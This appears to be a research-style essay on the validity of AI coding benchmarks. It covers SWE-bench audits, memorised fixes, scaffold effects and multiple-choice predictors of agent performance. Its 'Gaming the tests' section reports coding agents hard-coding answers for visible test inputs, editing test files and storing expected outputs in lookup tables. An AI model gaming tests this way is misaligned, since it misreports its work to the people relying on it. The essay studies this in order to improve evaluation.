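The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the true rate is higher if any of the other 362 are also faulty.

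Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) gave a lower estimate of 5% to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They examined 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Their estimate assumes that tasks most systems solve are sound. But a model that has memorized the original fix can solve a faulty task, so this method could miss some faults that OpenAI's reviewers found.

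Even when a task's tests are unfair, a patch that fails them may also be wrong. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches on 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR's main experiment was about patches that pass tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reviewed each patch on GitHub without being told who had written it, and either accepted it or asked for changes.

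The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and better tests could catch those faults. Others were too wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions, which a unit test can't easily check. These style faults matter if the score is meant to measure how well a model does a programmer's job, but not if it is only meant to measure whether the model writes code that works.

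The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The maintainers also had no automated checks to help them.

Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements for each patch. All five judgements matched for only 118 patches.

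### Remembering the fix

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public projects, and half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier, so the fixes are likely to be in the training data of any recent model. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models for memorized details of the tasks, with up to 15 turns to elicit them. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini produced the exact change for one task from a prompt that contained only the task's ID.

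GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A model can therefore pass an unfair test by using information memorized in training, which gives an advantage to models that have seen more of the benchmark.

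Executing the code doesn't protect against memorisation, since a memorised patch runs as well as an original one. CodeMMLU has the same problem with public HumanEval solutions, although a model has to memorise more to reproduce a whole patch than to recognise one among four options.

### Gaming the tests

A model can also exploit the test to pass without solving the problem. If an agent can see that the test for `longest_run` uses the list 12, 31, 33, it can add a line that returns 2 for exactly that list. It might also edit the test file.

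*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming tasks that make it easy to pass the tests without solving the problem, and caught the commercial coding agents OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code doing so. A language model that reviewed the agents' work was very good at spotting clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little. *SpecBench* (2026) does rely on hidden tests, but for longer projects. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check each type of query separately and the hidden ones combine them. Some agents built features that didn't work together, and others stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table.

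An agent can also overfit its code to the visible tests without deliberately cheating. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues discuss, models revised their patches for 449 tasks using tests that another system had generated. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed the generated tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose only from 179 to 187.

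SWE-bench keeps its tests hidden, so an agent can't copy the expected answers from them. The agent may still find the original fix if the sandbox contains the project's later history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes two precautions, cutting off network access and deleting all project history after the date of the issue. Without such precautions, a high score may partly measure how well an agent searches for the answer.

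### The same model with different tools

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets the model open files, edit code and run commands. Brand and Denain give these examples for SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% with a custom scaffold |
| GPT-4o | 23% with SWE-Agent | 33.2% with Agentless |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 33% with Epoch AI's tools | 57.6% with Agentless, as reported by DeepSeek |

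A 25-point gap between scaffolds for one model is larger than many gaps between models. If each company reports results with its own scaffold, a ranking of the scores partly reflects differences between the scaffolds. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the model doesn't need tools.

Execution-based tests, like multiple-choice questions, are open to misread answers. A program has to read the log of a test run to determine which tests passed. Wu and colleagues report that fixing faults in SWE-bench's log reader changed the verdicts on 79 patches for the Verified set.

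### What has replaced SWE-bench Verified?

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Leading systems also have such similar scores that they are hard to rank. The top five agents in the *SWE-ABS* study were only 2.4 points apart, while a score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page, people rewrote the task descriptions and added lists of requirements, and the average task involves changing 107 lines across four files. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

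In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of tasks that an automated filter had flagged. Two audits from outside OpenAI appear in a post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* and in *SWEPatchTest* (2026), whose own benchmark required tasks with reliable tests.

| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | Method | Tasks that failed the audit |
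|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first review | AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, second review | Five software engineers per task | 34.1% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | One person's audit of the full set | 15–24% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Quality score from a language model, plus a manual check | 36.9% |

The audits used different standards, but all found far too many bad tasks for a benchmark that people had hoped would fix the old one's problems.

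If 27.4% of tasks are broken, by OpenAI's count, a system that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 72.6%, so the best system, at 80.3%, must have passed some broken ones. Tests that are too easy account for only 4.1% of the benchmark in that review, so the system must also have passed at least 3.6% of the benchmark's tasks despite strict tests or poor descriptions. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or reproduced existing solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

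A newer benchmark, DeepSWE, avoids public fixes. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Handwritten tests check what the program does rather than how it is written, and agents have no internet access.

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, compared its benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro on 30 random tasks from each. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve stands to gain from this result, and a language model decided which solutions were correct. However, *SWEPatchTest* kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks after its own quality check, which supports the claim that DeepSWE's tests are better.

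Taking this much care limited the benchmark to 113 tasks, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, even if each agent tries every task several times.

The replacements are also changing quickly. Artificial Analysis' Japanese page *Coding Agent Indexの方法論* describes a version of the company's coding index that averages DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA. The newer version, described in *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, replaces DeepSWE with FrontierCode. Both versions include a set of questions about code repositories, so even an index for coding agents doesn't rely only on the code they write.

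### Do test cases make a benchmark too narrow?

Manh and colleagues argue that relying on test cases limits a benchmark's variety, and SWE-bench Verified supports this. All of its tasks come from 12 Python projects, and nearly half come from Django. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and annotators estimated that 91% of the tasks would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

But CodeMMLU never requires a model to write a program, and covering more topics doesn't make up for that omission. The argument for broader coverage works best for its knowledge questions, which have no natural unit test. Its code questions need test runs to check the answer options, so they can't include problems that nobody knows how to test.

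Execution-based benchmarks can also cover more than SWE-bench. MdEval tests repairs in 20 programming languages, and Terminal-Bench covers command-line work. The main obstacle is the work of writing good tests, which language models can't yet do reliably. Wu and colleagues report that the best system in *SWEPatchTest* wrote tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix for 59% of tasks. Its tests classified every sampled patch correctly on only 9% of tasks.

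### How a faulty standard lowers a correlation

Suppose a model writes 400 patches, half of them correct, and the tests make errors at the rates that Datacurve reported for SWE-Bench Pro:

| | Tests accept | Tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| 200 correct patches | 152 | 48 |
| 200 wrong patches | 17 | 183 |

Now imagine a multiple-choice test that is never wrong. The model chooses the right option for every problem where its patch is correct, and a wrong option for every other problem. Across the 400 problems, the correlation between its choices and the test verdicts is

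(152 × 183 − 48 × 17) / √(200 × 200 × 169 × 231) ≈ 0.68

where 169 and 231 are the total numbers of patches that the tests accept and reject. The multiple-choice test agrees perfectly with the truth, so the whole shortfall from 1 comes from errors in the execution-based tests. With DeepSWE's error rates, the correlation would be 0.99.

A more realistic multiple-choice test has errors of its own. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the correlations multiply:

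observed correlation = correlation of multiple choice with the truth × correlation of the tests with the truth

A multiple-choice test that correlates at 0.80 with the truth would then show only 0.80 × 0.68 ≈ 0.54 against these tests.

Weak tests affect rankings in roughly the same way. Yu, Cao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the original leaderboard and the one based on their stronger tests. If a multiple-choice test had a correlation of 0.90 with the stronger leaderboard, we would expect its correlation with the original to be only about 0.74. But the 0.82 comes from 30 leading agents with similar scores, and weak tests would change the rankings less in a group with a wider range of ability.

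When unfair tests make the same tasks impossible for every model, all the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes when some models have memorised the answers to those tasks or have better scaffolds.

Errors shared by both kinds of test can make a multiple-choice test look more valid than it is. A model that has memorised public solutions may do well at both choosing and writing code, which raises the correlation between the two sets of scores without showing that either test measures programming skill.

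There is also a limit to how much of a low correlation can be explained by errors in the execution-based tests. If a multiple-choice test had a correlation of 0.20 with the tests in the example, correcting for errors in those tests would raise it only to 0.29.

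## Do multiple-choice scores predict results on execution-based tests?

Tests of choosing code and tests of writing it can rank models in the same order even if the two skills are partly separate. The debugging benchmarks suggest that this sometimes happens for post-trained models. The rank correlation between scores for locating bugs and scores for repairing them was 0.80 in DebugEval and 0.91 in MdEval. Results on broader multiple-choice tests agree less well with results on tests that run code.

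### CodeMMLU against HumanEval

Manh and colleagues list overall CodeMMLU scores and HumanEval scores for 24 models. The rank correlation between the two is 0.48, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.75. That is some agreement, but not enough to choose a model by. Some models move a very long way:

| Model | HumanEval | Rank | CodeMMLU | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi1.5 34B Chat | 23.2% | 22 | 50.0% | 7 |
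| DeepSeek Coder 33B Instruct | 79.3% | 8 | 37.5% | 23 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite Instruct | 81.1% | 5 | 47.1% | 15 |
| Yi1.5 9B Chat | 39.0% | 19 | 48.2% | 10 |

(Tied models share a place in these rankings, so 22nd on HumanEval is last.)

The two largest moves may have little to do with coding. The HumanEval figure for the 34-billion-parameter Yi model could be a mistake, since it would be odd for that model to write code so much worse than the 9-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek Coder 33B scored 8.5% on CodeMMLU's completion questions and 5.3% on execution prediction, both far below chance, which suggests that the scoring program couldn't read many of its replies. Leaving out the Yi model raises the correlation to 0.57, and leaving out both models raises it to 0.63.

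Even then, coding skill may not explain the agreement. Among the 19 models that also have scores on MMLU, the general exam in 57 subjects, CodeMMLU has a rank correlation of 0.61 with HumanEval and 0.62 with MMLU. If CodeMMLU measured the ability to write code, its scores should correlate more strongly with a test of writing code than with an exam that includes law and history.

The overall CodeMMLU score depends mostly on knowledge and execution-prediction questions. Its completion questions allow a fairer comparison because they are HumanEval problems with answer options. For the ten models that Manh and colleagues compare directly, the rank correlation between choosing the right function and writing it is only about 0.2, averaging over the four positions of the answer key. Most of the disagreement comes from Mixtral, which is the worst of the ten at writing the functions and the best at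 choosing them. Without Mixtral, the correlation is just over 0.6. Adding GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet to the original ten gives 0.48. The correlation depends too much on which models are included to show whether the two formats agree.

Manh and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.61 between CodeMMLU's knowledge questions and its "real-world" problems. The real-world problems are themselves multiple-choice questions, on completion, blank-filling, repair and execution. Models wrote no code for either set, so the correlation is not evidence about practical programming.

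### An older benchmark with both formats

Fu, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *CodeApex*, gave models 250 multiple-choice questions from university exams on programming, data structures and algorithms. They also set 476 tasks that required writing a C++ function, and ran the results against tests. Ten models took both parts in English. Here are the rank correlations between their exam scores and the share of their functions that passed every test:

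| Writing task | All ten models | Without GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees a description of the function | 0.37 | −0.24 |
| It also sees the code that calls the function | 0.64 | 0.29 |

The two GPT models beat the others on both parts, which accounts for most of the agreement between them. The other eight models scored between 28% and 37% on the exam. With 250 questions, the margin of error is about six points, so the exam can barely distinguish these models from guessing, let alone from each other.

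Fu and colleagues also had a repair task, with 1,330 faulty programs written by students. Eight models have scores on both this task and the exam in Chinese, and the rank correlation is 0.93. However, that correlation depends partly on small differences in exam scores. Four of the eight models scored within 0.7 percentage points of each other on the exam, a difference of less than two questions. Reversing the order of those four would lower the correlation to 0.60.

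All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and many scored close to chance or had trouble with the answer format. The better evidence is from 2026 and concerns base models.

### Finding a substitute for running the agent

Labs can't predict which base models will become good coding agents by running them as agents, because five of the six that Yu and colleagues tested scored 0% on SWE-bench Verified.

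The standard tests for base models are also weak predictors of how well models perform as agents after post-training. Qin and colleagues found that base models' scores on MMLU, EvalPlus and a set of maths problems all correlated weakly with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Six of the base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their post-trained versions differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

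Qin and colleagues built APTBench in response, and Patch MCQ came a year later. Both are based on the idea that a base model can read the first 20 steps of another agent's work and choose the next one, even if it can't carry out 50 steps itself.

### How Patch MCQ works

Yu and colleagues started with successful runs by three strong models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3) working as agents on existing benchmarks. They replayed each run and used the task's tests to find the first edit after which the code passed, which they call the decisive step.

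Suppose an agent is repairing `longest_run`, and the tests are the two lists from earlier:

| Step | What the agent does | 12, 31, 33 | 31, 33, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the function | Fails | Passes |
| 2 | Changes the last line to `return run` | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | Changes the last line to `return max(best, run)` | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | Adds a comment | Passes | Passes |

The question shows the base model everything up to the end of step 2, and the model has to give the next action. The correct answer is step 3, the decisive step.

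The distractors come from seven other models, which propose actions from the same point in the history. Yu and colleagues apply each proposal to the code as it stood after step 2 and keep the ones that fail the tests. One distractor might update `best` inside the `if` branch. This would have repaired the original function, but the agent has since changed the last line to `return run`, so the updated `best` has no effect and the second list still fails. To reject this option, the model has to keep track of the agent's earlier edits to the file.

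The finished set has 756 four-option questions from DeepSWE tasks and 576 from SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues balanced the options for length and rotated them through all four positions. In the main version, the base model writes up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before the tester reads the probability it assigns to each answer letter, which is unusual for a test of base models.

Yu and colleagues use binary search to find the first edit after which the code passes the tests, which takes less computation than running the tests after every edit. They check that the final code passes, then repeatedly halve the range of edits to search. This finds the right edit as long as code that passes keeps passing. If an agent fixed a bug, broke the code again and fixed it a second time, the search could return the second fix.

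This design avoids some problems of older benchmarks. Every option has been run against the tests, and a wrong option can be nearly right, because failing one test is enough to reject it. But by this point the agent has usually found the right file and may have made most of the repair. A base model that chooses well has shown that it can judge the last step, but not that it can do the earlier work, which is much of debugging.

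### How well it ranked ten models

Yu and colleagues gave the questions to ten base models and compared the results with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. These are the results for the DeepSWE questions:

| Base model | Patch MCQ | Rank | SWE-bench Verified after post-training | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 Preview | 50.8% | 1 | 78.0% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.3% | 2 | 80.6% | 1 |
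| Nemotron Ultra | 46.1% | 3 | 70.7% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2% | 4 | 79.0% | 2 |
| Nemotron Super | 41.2% | 5 | 60.5% | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.5% | 6 | 71.3% | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 38.8% | 7 | 69.2% | 6 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 35.6% | 8 | 57.6% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 34.8% | 9 | 52.0% | 9 |
| Nemotron Nano | 28.7% | 10 | 38.8% | 10 |

The squared rank differences add up to 22, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 132/990 = 0.867. Patch MCQ puts 39 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the right order. The questions from SWE-bench Verified have a slightly higher correlation, 0.903, but they share their source with the agent test. The DeepSWE figure avoids this overlap because those tasks come from a separate benchmark.

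Patch MCQ is most reliable at the bottom of the table, where it ranks the last three models perfectly. Among the top seven, the rank correlation falls to 0.61, which matters more to a lab because it would presumably be choosing among strong models. In this case, though, a lab that picked the top scorer, Hy3, would have ended up only 2.6 points behind the best model.

The DeepSWE questions also predict well how the models rank on SWE-bench Multilingual (a correlation of 0.927), which has tasks in nine programming languages, and somewhat less well how they rank on Terminal-Bench (0.796). An appendix reports a correlation of only 0.61 for a third set of questions, from SWE-Bench Pro. The appendix labels this as a correlation with SWE-bench Verified, but its Patch MCQ figures for the other two sets match the paper's Terminal-Bench results, so the 0.61 may also be for Terminal-Bench.

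### Choosing compared with other tests

Yu and colleagues compared Patch MCQ with several other tests on the same ten base models:

| What the base model does | Does its code run? | ρ with SWE-bench Verified after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns probability to the decisive edit (DeepSWE) | No | 0.964 |
| Continues the agent's work, with 32 attempts (DeepSWE) | Yes | 0.951 |
| Chooses the decisive edit (SWE-bench Verified) | No | 0.903 |
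| Chooses the decisive edit (DeepSWE) | No | 0.867 |
| Completes code using other files in the repository (RepoBench) | No | 0.830 |
| Predicts a program's output (CRUXEval) | No | 0.758 |
| Solves competition problems (LiveCodeBench) | Yes | 0.455 |
| Writes short Python programs (MBPP) | Yes | 0.091 |
| Writes short Python functions (HumanEval) | Yes | −0.394 |

The HumanEval and MBPP results at the bottom of this table are a strong argument for multiple choice. Both tests run the model's code, which is supposed to make them more trustworthy, but base models' scores on them are nearly useless for predicting how the post-trained versions do on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues suggest that the base models' scores are too close together. All ten score between 67.2% and 86.0% on MBPP, while their post-trained versions range from 38.8% to 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The negative correlation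 for HumanEval is probably noise, because with ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.3, so it is not good evidence that writing good functions makes a model a worse agent.

The method in the table's second row predicts the order better than Patch MCQ does. The base model takes over at the decisive step and writes the next action, with up to three steps per attempt. A task counts as solved if any of the 32 attempts passes the tests. This method puts 41 of the 45 pairs in the right order, with two ties and two mistakes, while Patch MCQ gets six pairs wrong.

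A base model needs help to do this because it tends to continue the transcript, including made-up replies from the tools. Yu and colleagues fixed part of the problem by writing the opening characters of the tool command for the model. In a small trial, this raised the share of outputs with a usable command from 27% to 50%. The method also needs many test runs. With 120 DeepSWE tasks and 32 attempts at each, one model can produce 3,840 patches to check, whereas Patch MCQ needs no test runs once the questions exist.

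More attempts don't always raise the correlation. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 0.988 with 16 attempts to 0.906 with 32. With 32 attempts, the strongest models solved over 80% of the tasks, and Nemotron Ultra had caught up with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The test in the first row is accurate and takes little compute. The tester gives the model the agent's history and measures how unlikely the decisive edit is under the model, in bits per byte, so the model doesn't have to choose or write anything. Because this test also needs no distractors, rank correlation alone doesn't justify building multiple-choice questions.

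### What the scoring method changes

The same Patch MCQ questions give quite different correlations depending on how the tester reads the answers:

| What counts as the model's choice | DeepSWE questions | SWE-bench Verified questions |
|---|---|---|
| The option whose text has the fewest bits per byte | 0.665 | 0.578 |
| The most probable letter, with rotation | 0.806 | 0.842 |
| The same, after up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.867 | 0.903 |

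Models score higher when they see all four options together. Average accuracy on the DeepSWE questions is 41.1% when the models reason and answer with a letter, and 26.9% when the tester scores each option separately, which is hardly better than guessing. Reasoning helps less, and it doesn't help every model. Kimi K2 had the highest score of all on the SWE-bench Verified questions without reasoning, at 59.7%, but dropped to 52.3% with reasoning.

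The correct edit comes from the same agent as the steps before it, while other models wrote the distractors, so a base model might pick the correct edit because it matches the transcript's style. If so, the correct edit should look like the most natural continuation and score highest even when each option is scored separately. Separate scoring barely beats chance on the DeepSWE questions, which is some evidence against this. On the SWE-bench Verified questions it reaches 36.7%, which leaves more room for such a clue. A more direct check would show the model only the four edits, without the bug report or the agent's history.

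Rotation, which uses all four answer orders instead of one, raised average accuracy on the DeepSWE questions from 37.2% to 41.1%. The change ranged from a gain of 8.1 points for Hy3 to a loss of 0.5 points for Nemotron Nano, and it swapped the top two models. With a single order, DeepSeek V4 Pro comes first, as it does after post-training, and the rank correlation is 0.927 instead of 0.867. Using a single order is less careful, but it happens to predict slightly better here. Two swaps between neighbouring models account for the whole difference, so this is no reason to drop rotation.

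### Ten models with known results

Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and describe their correlations as indicative. With ten models, a ρ of 0.867 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.97. Some relationship almost certainly exists, but ten models are too few to show that writing tasks predict better than multiple-choice tasks, or that Patch MCQ predicts better than RepoBench.

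The researchers could also see which version of each method agreed best with the known results, because the post-trained models already existed. Picking the best of several scoring methods on ten models tends to overstate how well it will do on other models. A real forecast would require choosing the method first and then testing it on new models as they came out.

Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical training to control for differences between companies' post-training. Nemotron Nano then scored 28.5% on SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron Super 53.1% and Qwen 61.2%, the same order as their public versions. The three also ranked in this order on the Patch MCQ questions from SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, but Super ranked above Qwen on the DeepSWE questions. A random order of three models would be right one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that multiple-choice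 scores predict execution-based results.

### A flawed test that predicts just as well

APTBench should do badly if good prediction requires good questions, given how many faulty answer keys the audit found. It doesn't. Yu and colleagues ran it on the same ten base models, and its average score on software questions had a rank correlation of 0.879 with SWE-bench Verified. That is slightly higher than Patch MCQ's result on the DeepSWE questions. The separate multiple-choice parts vary a lot:

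| APTBench questions | Invalid, according to the audit | ρ with SWE-bench Verified after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the patch that fixes the issue | 27.2% | 0.830 |
| Choose the best plan for installing a project | Not audited | 0.818 |
| Choose the agent's next plan | 33.3% | 0.806 |
| Choose the solution to an installation error | 90.5% | 0.770 |
| Choose the code that contains the bug | Not audited | 0.377 |
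| Choose the test that reproduces the bug | 42.5% | 0.316 |

Scores on the questions about installation errors rank future coding agents fairly well, even though nine in ten of those questions supposedly have no uniquely correct answer. The questions about reproducing a bug have fewer faults but predict the rankings much less well, perhaps because models in the original study scored barely above chance on them.

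Scores on the bug-location questions also poorly predict results on execution-based tests. Each question gives the model the buggy file and four snippets from it, so the model doesn't have to search the repository. The correlation would be weak if good agents differ from bad ones mainly in how well they do that search, but ten models are too few to confirm this.

APTBench's other half raises a bigger doubt. It is about researching questions on the web: choosing what to search for, judging reports, and matching statements to the pages that support them. There is no debugging in it, and its average has a rank correlation of 0.903 with SWE-bench Verified, the same as Patch MCQ's better result. The highest figure for any part of APTBench, 0.988, comes from how closely the models' short answers to research questions in Chinese match the reference answers. (That is the best of 19 separate measures,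 so luck probably helped.)

Two rankings that agree this well with a third can't be very different from each other. If each correlates with it at 0.903, the correlation between the two must be at least

0.903² − (1 − 0.903²) ≈ 0.63

These ten models rank in fairly similar orders on a test of choosing code edits and a test of web research. General ability is the obvious explanation, since better base models do better on most things and make better coding agents. But it doesn't alone explain why MMLU and the maths problems were such poor predictors in Qin and colleagues' study. Part of the reason may be that those older tests are so easy that they don't separate the strongest models.

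Another possibility is that experience with agents' work raises scores on the tests. In Patch MCQ and much of APTBench, models must read long records of an agent's plans, commands and results. Qin and colleagues point out that developers increasingly add agent data to the first stage of training. A base model that has read many such records could do better on these questions and need less post-training to become an agent. The scores would then be useful for prediction, but they would provide little evidence about whether the model can judge code.

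### Predicting an ability without measuring it

Bits per byte can predict how models rank on execution-based tests even though it barely distinguishes working code from broken code. When the tester uses it to pick the right edit out of four, the models average 26.9% on the DeepSWE questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the bits per byte of the correct edit alone scores 0.964 at ranking the models on DeepSWE tasks, the best result for those tasks. Averaging over every step of the agent's run still gives 0.915, so the ranking depends little on using the edit that fixes the bug.

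This is acceptable for a lab that only wants to choose a base model. But multiple-choice scores may stop predicting execution results once a developer starts training for the multiple-choice test. In DebugEval, for example, extra training more than doubled one model's score for locating bugs without improving its repairs. Adding thousands of Patch MCQ questions to a base model's training data would probably raise its Patch MCQ score, but the ten-model study doesn't show that the resulting agent would be any better.

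### The same idea outside coding

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to medicine, law and finance, instruction following, and creative writing. Its test, RuDE, has 28,683 two-option questions and no coding tasks. For each question, one language model writes an answer that meets every item on a marking list, and another checks it. The first model then writes a version of about the same length that breaks between one and five chosen items. The base model being tested has to pick the better of the two answers.

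Across 16 base models, RuDE's scores had Pearson correlations above 0.9 with the post-trained versions' scores on the benchmarks that supplied the questions. MMLU scores correlated only weakly with the post-trained models' scores on the medical benchmark. Li and colleagues also gave three Qwen models the same further training on medical questions, and the models' final ranking matched RuDE's prediction. A newer 4-billion-parameter model overtook an older 7-billion-parameter one, so size alone didn't determine the result.

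Li and colleagues call a good multiple-choice score necessary but not sufficient, because a model might recognise a good answer without being able to write one.

Li and colleagues also tested two simpler ways of making the wrong option. In one, a language model rewrote a single passage of a good answer to introduce a mistake. A 30-billion-parameter base model scored 79.2% on the resulting questions and a 235-billion-parameter one scored 80.6%, so the test barely separated the two models. They think the edits left noticeable traces. The wrong options in CodeMMLU's fill-in-the-blank questions are also small changes to a correct original, and could have a similar weakness.

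The other method paired the best and worst of 32 answers written by a strong model. The two base models scored between 7.0% and 29.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the task was too hard, but a model that guesses between two options should still score 50%. The main results also include scores below 50%, though less extreme ones. Seven of the 16 models scored below that level on the easiest legal and financial questions, and the smallest Gemma model got only 37.9% of 4,542 questions right.

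Difficulty can't explain a score that far below chance. Either these models consistently preferred the worse answer, or many of their replies contained no readable choice. In the second case, RuDE would partly measure whether a base model can read a question thousands of tokens long and answer in the required format. That might well predict how the model performs after post-training, but not because the model could tell a good answer from a bad one.
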